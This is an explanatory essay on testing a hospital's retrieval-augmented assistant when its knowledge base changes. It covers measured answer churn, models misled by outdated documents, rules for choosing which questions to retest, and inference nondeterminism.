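On 18 November, Cloudflare engineers changed the access permissions on a database (Cloudflare, 2025). The query that built the feature file had always returned columns from one part of the database, and its author had assumed it always would. With the new permissions, it also returned columns from another part, and the duplicates pushed the file over the 200-feature limit. Programs across the network failed when they loaded the file, and websites returned error pages for about three hours.

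Nobody had edited the file's contents or the program that read them. Cloudflare had a limit on the file's size but did not check the file against it before sending it out, because it trusted a file made by its own systems. The company plans, among other remedies, to check its own configuration files as strictly as user input.

The engineers struggled to diagnose the fault because only part of the database had the new permissions at first. Every five minutes the system might produce a good file or a bad one, so the network recovered and failed again, and the team initially suspected an attack. A hospital that rebuilt its index automatically from several sources could face the same confusion if a nurse got a correct answer at ten o'clock and a wrong one five minutes later.

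Cloudflare was also moving customers from an old version of its program to a new one. When given the same bad file, the new version stopped with an error, while the old one kept running and gave every request a score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away many genuine visitors. A crash is disruptive, but it makes the problem obvious. A language model that receives a bad passage will normally keep answering, as the old version did.

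### Checking rules for consistency

In the 1980s, engineers working on expert systems faced a problem more like the hospital's. These programs stored specialist knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if–then rules, and a separate general-purpose program, the inference engine, applied them. Staff could change what the system advised by editing the rules, without touching the engine. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON, one of the best-known expert systems, to work out which components a customer's order needed. The company kept launching products, so its staff had to keep revising the rules, which eventually numbered in the thousands.

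Researchers wrote programs to check such rules automatically. At Stanford, one team built a checker for ONCOCIN, a system that advised on cancer treatment. Suppose the hospital stored its dosing advice in the same way:

- If the drug is A and the patient is an adult, the maximum is 40 mg.
- If the drug is A and the patient is an adult, the maximum is 20 mg.
- If the drug is A and the patient is an adult with poor kidney function, the maximum is 20 mg.

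A checker can report that the first two rules conflict, because they have the same conditions but different conclusions. It can report that the third rule is unnecessary if the second is correct, since the second already covers those patients. It can also list combinations that no rule covers, such as drug A for a child. It needs no medical knowledge to do this, because it only compares conditions and conclusions. The comparison is possible because each condition and conclusion comes from a fixed list of values.

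The checker's lack of medical knowledge also limits what it can find. If every rule still specified 40 mg after the safe maximum had dropped to 20 mg, the rules would be consistent and the checker would pass them. If nobody had listed pregnancy as a possible condition, the checker couldn't report missing rules for pregnant patients. A specialist had to find such errors by reading the rules or examining the system's advice on real cases.

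Rules could also interfere with each other through the engine that ran them. When the conditions of several XCON rules held at once, the engine of OPS5, the language they were written in, selected one to apply next, favouring rules that matched newer information or had more specific conditions. A new rule could therefore run before an old one that nobody had edited, and change everything that followed. Similarly, a new passage about drug A can push the painkiller warning out of the top five. Digital's engineers later reorganised XCON under a method called RIME, which made the intended order of work explicit instead of leaving it to the engine.

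### Why free text is different

The hospital could try to apply the aviation argument to its assistant. The documents would take the place of the data file, the retriever and generator would take the place of f, and the hospital would need to show that the assistant answers correctly for every permitted set of documents. Software can enforce some limits on the documents, such as requiring each guideline to have a title, an owner, an expiry date and no more than a certain number of pages. But these rules don't restrict what an author can say in a guideline, and nobody can specify the full range of permitted meanings.

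Engineers can verify a program without testing every data table it might use, so the number of possible texts is not the main obstacle to verifying an assistant. A correction table for an engine sensor might have 100 entries, each with 65,536 possible values, which allows about 10⁴⁸¹ different tables. A 100-word passage from a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows only 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences, most of which are gibberish. Engineers can verify the program that uses the table because numbers have an order and the program does simple arithmetic with them. If the arithmetic is correct at both ends of the range, and an analysis shows that nothing unusual happens in between, the engineers have covered values that nobody has tried.

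Sentences have no such order, so a tester cannot try boundary values and cover everything between them. "The maximum is 20 mg, including for patients on drug B" and "The maximum is 20 mg, except for patients on drug B" differ by one word and give opposite advice about those patients. Another author might reword the whole sentence without changing the advice. A tester who has seen the generator handle both sentences correctly has learned little about how it will handle a third that says "unless the consultant has agreed otherwise".

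Text can also change how the generator treats other text, whereas the coordinates of one waypoint in a navigation database don't affect how the software reads the next. A passage that begins "This protocol replaces all earlier dosing advice" may rightly lead the generator to disregard the other four passages, but the same sentence in an old handout may lead it to disregard the current guideline. Because the documents serve partly as data and partly as instructions, checking each one separately would not be enough even if someone could define a valid document.

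The hospital could still take some facts out of the prose. It might keep maximum doses in a table, with a drug, a number and a unit in each row, and have ordinary code display them. Engineers could verify that code for every permitted row, and pharmacists could then update the table much as an airline updates its database. The exceptions, warnings and reasons would remain in sentences. The hospital can test how the assistant handles those in its current documents, but the results don't guarantee that it will handle a new guideline correctly.

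## How much do answers change when only the documents do?

Nobody can verify a retrieval-augmented assistant in advance for every document it might receive, so the effects of an update have to be measured. Some answers should change and others should not, so a simple count of changed answers would mislead. The hospital's new guideline on drug A could lead to any of the outcomes below.

| | The answer changes | The answer stays the same |
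|---|---|---|
| It should change | Needed change: 40 mg becomes 20 mg | Missed change: the nurse still reads 40 mg |
| It should not change | Unwanted change: the answer on drug B loses its warning | No problem |

An answer that changes from 40 mg to a confused mix of 40 mg and 20 mg also counts as a missed change, because the nurse still doesn't get the right dose.

Researchers have mostly studied these outcomes separately. Some have measured how much answers change when a collection grows, whether or not the changes are desirable. Others have given a generator outdated documents and counted the changes its answers missed.

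### Enlarging a collection sevenfold

Ning and Li made the most careful measurement of how much answers change in general, using a method they call the Snapshot Compatibility Audit. They used web pages from FineWeb, a large public collection that a search service had divided into seven parts, or shards. The assistant could search one shard in the old snapshot and all seven in the new one, with the same generator (DeepSeek's V4-Flash), prompt and retrieval settings. They asked it 400 real Google queries from Natural Questions and 200 trivia questions from TriviaQA.

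The assistant answered every question twice with each snapshot. The retrieved documents were identical both times, so any difference between the two answers came from the generator. A language model compared the answers in pairs and judged whether they gave the same fact. It was not given the correct answer or told which snapshot was used for each answer.

Let k be 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they don't. For one question, with two answers from the old snapshot and two from the new:

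w = ½ [k(old₁, old₂) + k(new₁, new₂)]

c = ¼ [k(old₁, new₁) + k(old₁, new₂) + k(old₂, new₁) + k(old₂, new₂)]

Excess churn is the average of w − c over all questions, where w is the agreement within snapshots and c is the agreement across them.

For the question whose answer went from *The Devastator* to *The Executor* in both runs, w = 1 and c = 0, so it contributes 1, the maximum. If a generator instead picks between two answers at random with equal probability, both before and after an update, any two of its answers agree half the time. Then w and c both average ½, and the excess churn averages zero. A tester who compared one answer from each snapshot would still see a "change" in half of such questions.

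On Natural Questions, answers from different snapshots disagreed in 21.125% of comparisons. Repeated answers from the same snapshot disagreed in 10.875%. The excess churn was therefore

21.125 − 10.875 = 10.25 percentage points,

with a 95% interval from 7.2 to 13.4. About half of the apparent change was ordinary variation in the generator.

The correction matters even more for a test that compares wording. The wording differed in 81% of comparisons across snapshots, but it also differed in 75% of comparisons between repeats, so only 6.4 percentage points can be attributed to the larger collection. A hospital that compared the text of its 400 answers before and after an update would find differences in most of them, but would learn little about the effect of the update.

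Almost all of the 10.25-point average comes from a few questions whose answers switched outright, rather than from slight shifts across many questions. Ning and Li found 40 "stable flips" among the 400 questions, where both old answers agree with each other, both new answers agree with each other, and no old answer agrees with a new one. These 40 questions account for 10 of the 10.25 points, and the other 360 account for the remaining 0.25.

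The retrieved documents changed far more than the answers did. The two snapshots shared an average of 1.19 of the eight documents retrieved per question, and no question kept all eight. The answers still agreed in 79% of comparisons across snapshots.

Answers can also change and change back. The researchers ran an intermediate snapshot with three shards and found 12 questions whose answers flipped when the number of shards went from one to three and again when it went from three to seven. Six of those questions ended with their original answer. A hospital that compared only Monday's and Friday's answers could miss a wrong dose in Wednesday's answer.

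### Why accuracy hides the changes

Someone watching only the accuracy score would have seen almost none of this. On Natural Questions, the share of answers that exactly matched a reference answer fell by 1.5 points. Pairing the first answer from each snapshot, and then the second, gives 800 comparisons:

- 46 went from matching the reference answer to not matching it;
- 34 went the other way;
- 155 went from one non-matching answer to another with a different meaning.

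The score shows only the net loss of 12 in 800, or 1.5%. The 155 don't affect it, and neither do 35 of the 40 stable flips, because none of the four answers for each matched the reference. For example, the system first dated the birth of a television character's baby to 4 April 2002 and later to 16 May 2002, and neither date matched the reference.

These counts include some chance variation. An answer that fails to match may still be correct, since a long answer can contain the right name and fail an exact comparison.

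The other two comparisons gave positive excess churn as well, while accuracy moved the other way.

| Test | Questions | Excess churn in meaning | Stable flips | Change in exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 400 | 10.25 points | 40 | −1.50 points |
| TriviaQA | 200 | 2.125 points | 5 | +1.25 points |
| Natural Questions, second generator | 100 | 8.75 points | 6 | +3.00 points |

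For the last row, Ning and Li reran 100 of the original 400 questions with the same evidence on another DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, through a different interface. On those 100 questions, the first generator had shown 9.25 points of excess churn and no change in accuracy.

Churn can improve answers as well as harm them. The correct answers to these questions did not depend on how many shards the system could search, so a perfect update would have corrected the wrong answers and kept the right ones. Some flips did correct an answer, such as the one that supplied the actor who plays Jill Bigelow. Others made the answer neither better nor worse. When asked for the top three horses in the Grand National, with no year given, the system switched from the 2013 result to the 2019 one. Excess churn includes both needed and unwanted changes, so someone has to read the flips to tell them apart.

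### From a sevenfold expansion to a routine update

These percentages would be a poor forecast for a hospital. Going from one shard to seven is a far larger update than adding a guideline of twelve passages to a knowledge base of 10,000, which enlarges it by 0.12%. The shards were always added in the same order, so the result may depend on which pages they happened to contain. Both generators came from the same company. The judge was also a language model, although a second judge from OpenAI agreed with it on 95.7% of the 1,400 pairs that both labelled.

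The documents are another reason for caution. They were general web text, and the generator's exact-match accuracy was highest without them, at 17.6% on Natural Questions compared with 15.1% with all seven shards. A generator's answers may change more when its evidence is weak than when it has a clear dosing guideline. But a generator that relies heavily on its documents is more likely to answer wrongly when given the wrong passage. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger in a hospital.

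*RAG Meets Temporal Graphs* (2025) tested a more ordinary kind of growth. It started with a knowledge base of 384 transcripts of company earnings calls from 2020 to 2023, then added 96 from 2024. The 656 test questions depended only on the earlier years, so no correct answer should have changed. With standard retrieval, the share of correct content in the answers fell from 38.5% to 36.6%. Refusals rose by about as much and incorrect content hardly changed, so the new transcripts mostly made the system fail to find information it had found before.

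The other five retrieval methods in the comparison also scored lower, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. All six methods used the same generator and questions, so their losses are weaker evidence than six independent experiments would provide. The scores also don't account for variation between runs, and they are net figures, so larger gains and losses could have partly cancelled out. Still, the declines are consistent with the lost warning on drug B.

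Editing existing documents can also cause problems. When Kim and colleagues deliberately altered documents, 4.9% to 10.2% of their checks on the answers failed across five datasets.

### When the outdated document is still there

Answers readily change when they need to if the generator sees only the current document. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 real reversals of official advice in medicine, law, software and platform policy. For each reversal, they wrote one document with the current advice and one with the old. They asked six open-weight models 87 medical questions, giving them the current document for each and telling them to follow it. Four models answered all 87 correctly, and the other two each got 86 right.

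The models followed some of the outdated documents almost as often. Ahmed and colleagues asked each question without any document and kept only those the model answered correctly. Then they asked again with the outdated document. Llama 3.1 70B switched away from 58 of its 64 correct medical answers. Across four open-weight models and the four fields, the share of correct answers lost ranged from 17%, in software, to 91%, in medicine. Greater knowledge didn't help much in medicine. GPT-5.5, a far more accurate model, switched away from 74 of its 83 correct answers after one outdated document.

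The instruction to follow the document caused much of the loss of correct answers. Two smaller models lost 30% and 37% of their correct medical answers without it, and 66% and 75% with it. Hospitals would have good reasons to include such an instruction, because they want answers based on their own guidelines rather than on the model's training data. But it also makes leaving an old guideline in the index more harmful.

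Perhaps more often, the generator receives the old and new versions together. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, built a benchmark for this case from monthly copies of Wikipedia. Their software found sentences whose facts had changed from one month to the next, and a language model wrote a question for each, with the old and the new answer. The benchmark has 96,124 questions, of which they used a sample of 10,000. They gave each generator the current date and the date of every passage, and told it to prefer the most recent information.

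The table compares two kinds of prompt, each with four passages, one of which contains the current answer. In one kind, the other three passages are only on a similar subject. In the other kind, one of those three gives an outdated version of the answer.

| Generator | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
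| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.7% | 80.8% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.4% | 68.5% | 5.2% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases, the generator responded that it did not know. A single outdated passage roughly tripled the largest model's rate of wrong answers and raised the smallest model's rate almost fivefold. Extra passages that were merely irrelevant did little harm.

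The order of the passages also mattered, but in opposite directions for different models. With seven passages in the prompt, Qwen 2.5 7B gave wrong answers 41% of the time when the newest came first and 16% when the oldest came first. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 11% and 22%. A rule for ordering passages that reduces one model's errors could increase another's.

Better retrieval would keep this problem from reaching the generator, but Ouyang and colleagues found that simply favoring recent documents also pushed out current ones. Without that preference, their search engine put an outdated document in its top five for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. With it, the figures fell to 50% for outdated documents and 70% for current ones. Ordinary retrieval does not distinguish between versions of a document, as *VersionRAG* (2025) illustrates with software manuals that differ by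 release.

The three generators in the table date from 2024, and newer models do better when both the old and new versions are present. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested this with a reform that changed thousands of facts at once. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and abolished its districts. Given an old and a new passage about the same place, small models whose training had not covered the reform gave outdated answers 14–30% of the time, compared with 0–5% for five models whose training had covered it.

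Those five also differed from the others in size or maker, so their prior knowledge may not be the whole explanation. If prior knowledge does explain much of the difference, a hospital has less reason to be reassured, because a generator may have learned a new national guideline in training but will not have learned a ward protocol that the hospital wrote last week.

### Newer documents and current ones

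Using Wikipedia makes the task in *HoH* easier, because nearly every outdated passage is older than the correct one and a generator can succeed by always choosing the latest. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, built a harder test with 144 questions and real web pages. Some of the misleading pages were newer than the correct one but answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the world.

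Given only the correct evidence, GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of 144 questions correctly. Adding outdated pages reduced this to 64.6% (9 fewer correct answers), and a mixture of outdated and off-target pages reduced it to 55.6% (22 fewer). Qwen3.8-27B lost 6.3 and 8.3 percentage points, so the extra loss from the mixture differed considerably between the two models.

The hospital could easily create such a page by adding a new protocol for drug A in children, with a maximum of 10 mg, and leaving the adult guideline unchanged. The correct answer for adults would still be 20 mg. If the generator treats the newer document as a replacement for the adult guideline, that answer will change when it shouldn't, even though both documents are correct and up to date.

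Two models could use an expiry date stated in the prompt but seldom worked one out from the dates of the documents. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals and showed each model the old document twice, with the date for "today" set once before the advice lapsed and once after. The right response is to follow the document the first time and reject it the second. Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B made that switch in only 6 and 7 of the 50 cases. When the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, they made it in at least 47.

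Medical literature often has no expiry date. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) gave five models questions about medicines, together with research abstracts from different years. Contradictions between very similar abstracts made the answers less accurate and less consistent. A newer abstract does not necessarily supersede an older one, and two studies may simply disagree.

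A generator can also rely on the wrong date. Many systems record when they collected a copy of a document, which may differ from when its author last revised it. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) put an older and a newer revision of the same Wikipedia page into the prompt, each labelled with its true revision date. They then swapped only the collection dates, so that the older revision, instead of the newer one, appeared to have been collected on the day the question asked about.

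Across 595 pages, the swap lowered accuracy by 38 to 51 percentage points in five open-weight models. Qwen 2.5 72B fell from 77% correct to 28%. In a further test on 128 pages, accuracy still fell by 38 to 51 points despite an instruction not to choose by collection date. The swap had only small effects on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on those pages, so stronger models may have largely overcome this weakness.

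A hospital that runs a smaller model on its own computers could still have this problem. For example, the current guideline might have entered the index yesterday, and today someone moves an archive folder, which makes the software import last year's version again with today's date. Oh and colleagues tested this pattern, and the five open-weight models scored 29 to 40 points lower than when the two dates were swapped. Swapping dates had much less effect when both were far from the date in the question, so a nurse who got the wrong dose today might get the right one a few weeks later, even though nobody had corrected anything.

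## Can one tell in advance which answers an update will affect?

The hospital could ask all 400 questions again after every update, but most updates concern only a few subjects. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) explains that software engineers call a test selection method "safe" if it never leaves out a test that the change could affect. Safe methods trace dependencies through source code, so they don't work for a retrained model, whose behaviour changes without any edit that an engineer can read. A document update is easier to handle because the retriever chooses passages by comparing numbers, and anyone who keeps those numbers can often work out which choices a new document will change.

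### The top-k rule

Suppose the retriever compares each question with every passage (exact search), the vectors of unchanged passages stay the same, and a passage's score depends only on that passage and the question. Let s(q, p) be the score of passage p for question q, and let t(q) be the score of the passage in kth place, the last one to reach the generator. Then:

- adding p changes the top-k only if s(q, p) > t(q);
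- deleting p changes the top-k only if p was in it;
- editing p counts as deleting the old version and adding the new one.

Adding p does not change any other passage's score, so the old top-k passages still outrank all the other old passages. Only p can displace one of them, and to do so it must outscore the lowest. Deleting a passage changes the top-k only if the passage was in it, in which case the next-ranked passage takes the free place. If two scores are equal, the outcome depends on how the software breaks ties, so a careful tester would treat a tie as a change.

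The old value of t(q) is enough even when an update contains both additions and deletions. A deletion changes t(q) only if it removes a top-k passage, and in that case the question needs another test anyway. After the update, though, the hospital has to record the new values. If a deletion lowers one question's fifth-place score from 0.71 to 0.66, a passage that arrives the following week and scores 0.68 will enter the top five, but someone comparing it with the old 0.71 would miss it.

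With this rule, an engineer could have caught the lost warning on drug B before release. A record of the retrieved passages alone would not have been enough. If the record had also included the fifth-place score of 0.71, the engineer could have seen that a new passage scoring 0.72 would take fifth place.

Computer scientists call this kind of search a reverse query, because it starts from a passage and finds the questions that would retrieve it, rather than the other way round. *Inverse Queries For Multidimensional Spaces* (2011) gives the example of finding the customer searches that return a particular product. When each question retrieves the k passages closest to it, the task is reverse nearest-neighbour search.

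Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HRNN*, use the same idea to keep an index of neighbours up to date. When a new point o arrives in a dataset D, the affected points are

{x ∈ D : δ(x, o) < r(x)}

where δ is distance and r(x) is the distance from x to its current kth neighbour. With recorded questions in place of D, and high scores in place of short distances, this is the top-k rule for additions. Checking every point is too slow for the collections of millions that Xia and colleagues work with, so they check only points that have the new point's neighbours among their own. Their shortcut can miss some affected points, which a hospital should not accept when it can afford the full check.

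They also point out that an affected point can be far from the new one if it has few close neighbours. In the hospital, a question on a thinly documented subject has a low t(q), so a passage on a rather different subject can enter its top five. A pharmacist who looked only for questions resembling the new guideline would miss that question.

### Forty new passages and 400 questions

Suppose the hospital adds the guideline on drug A and several ward protocols, 40 passages in all, and deletes nothing. Checking every new passage against every recorded question takes 40 × 400 = 16,000 comparisons. If each vector has 1,024 numbers, that is about 16 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. Four of the results might look like this:

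| Question | Fifth-place score before | Best new passage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum daily dose of drug A | 0.78 | 0.86 | Different evidence |
| Drug B with poor kidney function | 0.71 | 0.72 | Different evidence |
| Antidote to a rare poison | 0.41 | 0.45 | Different evidence |
| Storing eye drops after opening | 0.80 | 0.34 | Same evidence |

Suppose 22 of the 400 questions receive different evidence. At a minute per answer, a pharmacist could read the 22 new answers in 22 minutes, compared with 6 hours and 40 minutes for all 400.

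If the new passages were a random sample of the same kind of material as the old ones, about 8 questions would retrieve different passages, because each of the five retrieved passages would be new with probability 40/10,040. But a guideline concentrates on a few drugs, and pharmacists write test questions about the drugs that have guidelines, so a higher number is plausible. The saving disappears in very large updates. In Ning and Li's sevenfold expansion, every question lost at least one of its documents, so the rule would have required rerunning every test.

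### Same input, same chances

For the 378 questions, the generator receives exactly what it received before. In the notation used earlier, if R(q, C′) = R(q, C), then

P(y | q, C′) = P(y | q, C)

for every possible answer y. The answers may still vary from run to run, but each is as likely as it was before the update. If testers had asked the question 20 times and received the right dose every time, those 20 results would count equally as evidence about the new snapshot. An engineer doing a regression analysis could therefore return ✓ for properties of these 378 answers that the earlier tests had established, and "?" for the other 22.

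The equation holds only if the whole input stays the same, including the order of the passages, their titles and dates, the instructions and any earlier conversation. Many assistants add today's date to the prompt, so the input changes every day. Testers can hold the date fixed while they compare snapshots, but they then need separate tests to check whether answers change as time passes.

In *FinCacheServe*, Zeng and Jin (2026) apply similar reasoning to save computing time. Their system answers questions about company filings and reuses an old answer only if the document versions, the model, its settings and a fingerprint of the evidence (a short code calculated from it) all match. It also keeps an index from each document to the answers that depend on it, and cancels those answers when a filing is revised. Over 2,230 requests, the system reused answers for 53%, and none of its output relied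 on an outdated version of a document. In a separate test of 208 requests, it gave 46 outdated answers with its freshness checks switched off.

The index alone would miss a case like drug B, so the evidence from a fresh search must also match the original evidence exactly. *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that accepts highly similar evidence, provided the new passages still support the old answer. Drug B's answer kept four of its five passages, so a hospital that checked only the overlap might have reused the test result after the warning had gone.

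### When the retriever breaks the rule

Many real retrievers fail at least one of the conditions. Keyword search does, because its scores depend on the whole collection. In a simple version, a word found in n of N passages has the weight ln(N/n). Suppose "kidney" appears in 100 of the 10,000 passages and "dialysis" in 115. Their weights are 4.61 and 4.47, so for a question containing both words, a passage with only "kidney" outranks one with only "dialysis". The hospital then adds 40 passages, 30 of which mention kidneys but not dialysis. The weight of "kidney" falls to 4.35 while "dialysis" stays at 4.47, so the two old passages swap places. If they were in fifth and sixth place, the evidence for the question may change even though no new passage has entered the top five.

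Approximate indexes cause a different problem because, to save time, they compare a question with only some of the passages. A common type called HNSW links each passage to a limited number of neighbours and searches by following the links. A new passage can replace some links, so the search may take another route and return different old passages. Another type, IVF, groups passages into clusters and searches only the clusters nearest the question. As long as the clusters stay fixed, the top-k rule still won't miss a question whose IVF results change, though it may select one whose search never reaches the new passage.

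Wang and Tallent (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, tested these two types and a third by adding about 1,980 documents to an index of about 7,920. On average, about 80% of each question's old top 50 remained, and the remaining documents kept their order for all 100 questions. Exact search should lose about as many if the new documents resemble the old ones, since the old ones make up 7,920/9,900 = 80% of the enlarged collection, so the losses are not evidence that approximation caused errors. But Wang and Tallent did not run exact search for comparison, and an average could hide a few questions for which the search missed documents it should have found. The hospital has only 10,000 passages, so it can use exact search and avoid this uncertainty.

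New vectors for old passages invalidate every recorded score. When Wang and Tallent ran the same searches with three different embedding models, any two models agreed on only 43% to 54% of the top 50 documents. Storing vectors with fewer digits had a much smaller effect. The format that differed most from full precision moved a vector by about 0.006, which could change a score by at most that much if the question's vector has length 1 and stays the same. That could still reverse the order of passages with very close scores, so testers might also select questions where a new passage falls just short of fifth place.

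An update can change the vectors without changing the text. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) describes assistants on small offline devices, which often receive ready-made vectors along with the text because calculating them on the device is slow. The vectors alone determine which passages the retriever returns. A hospital that compared only the documents in two update packages could find no difference and still get different answers.

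Some assistants retrieve perhaps 50 candidates and use a second model, a reranker, to choose the best five. The hospital can apply the rule to the 50 candidates, because if they are unchanged, a reranker that gives repeatable results will choose the same five. By the random-sample estimate, adding 40 passages would then select about 72 of the 400 questions, compared with 8 if the assistant retrieved only five passages. Checking only the final five would be unsafe if the reranker compares candidates with each other, for example to remove near-duplicates, because a new passage could affect the choice without being chosen.

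Deletion is harder in systems that use a language model to combine facts from many documents into a graph and summarize parts of the graph. The text of a deleted document can survive in a summary that no longer names its sources. *Lightfoot* (2026) found five such systems that let users delete a document, but none that documented or tested whether the result matched a graph built without that document.

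Assistants that search in several steps are the hardest case. The assistant in *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) keeps a list of the facts it needs and searches until it has found them or used up its search budget, and each result affects what it searches for next. If its model always gave the same output for the same input, checking every search in a recorded run would be enough, because an unchanged first result would lead to the same second search. But model output is usually partly random, so another run may include a search that no recorded run contains. Ning and Li tested only single searches and left open how changes build up or cancel out over several steps.

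### Running the search instead of predicting it

For most single-search designs, the hospital can avoid these difficulties by running the new retriever on all 400 questions, without generating answers, and comparing the finished prompts with the old ones. Exact search over 10,040 passages would need about 4 million comparisons, which is still a small job. The top-k rule is then mainly useful as a quick check on a draft document or on a very long list of questions.

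This direct comparison works only if the retriever returns the same passages each time it searches the same index. Wang and Tallent found that approximate search can be repeatable, although Xu and colleagues warned that it can vary from run to run. Wang and Tallent built each type of index five times from the same stored vectors, with fixed random seeds, and got identical results every time. Searches on a graphics processor and across four machines were just as repeatable. A commercial search service may not give its customers that much control, so the hospital should search the unchanged index twice before trusting a comparison.

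### When the generator is not fixed

The argument about equal chances also assumes that only the input affects the generator, which is not true on most servers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending a model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, a setting where the software always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

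The cause is that computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together to save time, and the size of the group affects the order of the additions. When two candidates for the next word are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide between them, and the rest of the text may then diverge. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed controls only the deliberate randomness in choosing words. The problem remains at higher temperatures because, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), rounding can alter the probabilities from which the software draws.

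Server load is therefore a hidden input. If the hospital tests the assistant at night and nurses use it at nine in the morning, the chances of each answer may differ slightly even with the same documents. Thinking Machines Lab removed the effect by keeping the order of additions the same for groups of any size, and all 1,000 texts were then identical. In a separate speed test, this method increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a program that organisations can use to run models on their own machines.

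Stored calculations are another hidden input. Servers commonly keep the calculations for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect on small models, sending requests one at a time so that grouping could not affect the results. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched token for token. On 100 school mathematics problems, reuse changed the wording of two responses from a model with 16-bit weights and 43 from a version compressed to 4 bits, which an organisation might run on modest hardware. Some answers became right and others wrong, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

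Some servers also cache the model's computations on retrieved passages, and *Contiguity, Not Importance* (2026) points out that these become stale when someone edits the source document. The prompt would then show 20 mg while the model still used computations from the passage that said 40 mg. The hospital should clear these caches with every update.

If another company runs the model, that company may replace the model without notice. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 hosted model services every hour for more than four months. They sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it returned for the first token of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 services. None of the companies they contacted confirmed a particular change, though one said it made changes regularly. The check costs about $0.14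 a year at one OpenAI model's prices, but only 23% of the services they could reach through one large marketplace returned the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method that needs only the text of the replies.

Neither a dated model name nor the code returned with each reply shows a customer whether earlier test results still apply. OpenAI describes this code as identifying the system behind the reply. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 replies from six OpenAI model names over two months, using the same prompt and settings each time. Even the steadiest name, a dated version from May 2024, returned 37 different codes. This doesn't prove that the model changed, because OpenAI does not explain exactly what the codes mean. Chauvin and colleagues had found no changes in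 the 19 OpenAI services they tracked in 2025, so many codes may reflect different machines or software running the same model.

After the update, the hospital can repeat some of the 378 questions whose evidence did not change. If their answers differ more than repeated answers did before the update, the documents cannot be the reason, and the hospital should suspect the generator or the server.

### Questions nobody has recorded

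The method covers only the questions in the record. If a nurse types "how much A can I still give tonight?", that question has a different vector from the recorded question about the maximum daily dose, so it has its own top five and its own t(q). An update can therefore change the evidence for one wording but not the other.

The hospital could also compare the new passages with every question its staff asked last year. For 100,000 questions and 40 passages, that is 4 million comparisons. Most of those questions have no approved answer, but the hospital would learn how many would now receive different evidence, and on which subjects. If staff kept asking the same kinds of question, the share affected in the log would be a fair estimate of the share affected next month. The 22 in 400 is a weaker guide because pharmacists chose those questions for testing. An update can also change what people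 ask. Once the hospital announces a lower dose of drug A, nurses will have questions about patients already taking 40 mg, which nobody had reason to ask before.

### Unchanged answers can be wrong

The method detects changed evidence but not whether an answer is wrong, so a pharmacist still has to judge the 22 cases. Zeng and Jin make a similar distinction, counting an answer as outdated if it does not match the current documents on record and assessing its factual accuracy separately.

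The 378 also need some attention. Suppose the new passage on drug A had scored 0.77 instead of 0.86, just below the fifth-place score of 0.78. The question would have kept its old evidence and joined the 378, and the assistant would have kept answering 40 mg. The earlier test results would still describe its behaviour accurately, but the approved answer they were based on would be out of date. To find such cases, someone has to read the new guideline and list the approved answers it makes wrong, whether or not the retriever returns the new passages.

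## How can answers be tested when the correct answers have changed too?

Suppose a new guideline in a hospital's knowledge base lowers the dose of drug A from 40 mg to 20 mg a day, but the approved answer in the regression test is still 40 mg. The test will fail if the assistant correctly answers 20 mg and pass if it gives the outdated dose.

A failed test can therefore mean either a fault or a proper update, and nobody can tell which from the list of failures. Testers call the source of expected results an oracle, and the difficulty of getting a reliable one is the oracle problem. In most software the expected results change only when someone changes the requirements, but in the hospital any edited document might change them.

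The stored answers in public test sets can go out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, took five well-known sets of factual questions, picked out the questions whose answers can change over time, and looked up the current answers on the web. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to those questions were out of date. One set still listed China as the world's most populous country. Across eight models and the five sets, on 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the stored one was old. These figures are rough, because the automatic lookup was right in only about 90% of the cases that people checked.

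### Linking expected answers to their sources

*Automating System Test Case Classification and Prioritization for Use Case-Driven Testing* (2019) sorts old tests into three groups after a change. The hospital could sort its old tests the same way.

| Group | In the hospital | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable | The retrieved passages and the correct answer are both unchanged | Keep the earlier result |
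| Retestable | The passages have changed, but the approved answer is still correct | Ask again and compare |
| Obsolete | The approved answer is no longer correct | Have a pharmacist write a new one, then ask again |

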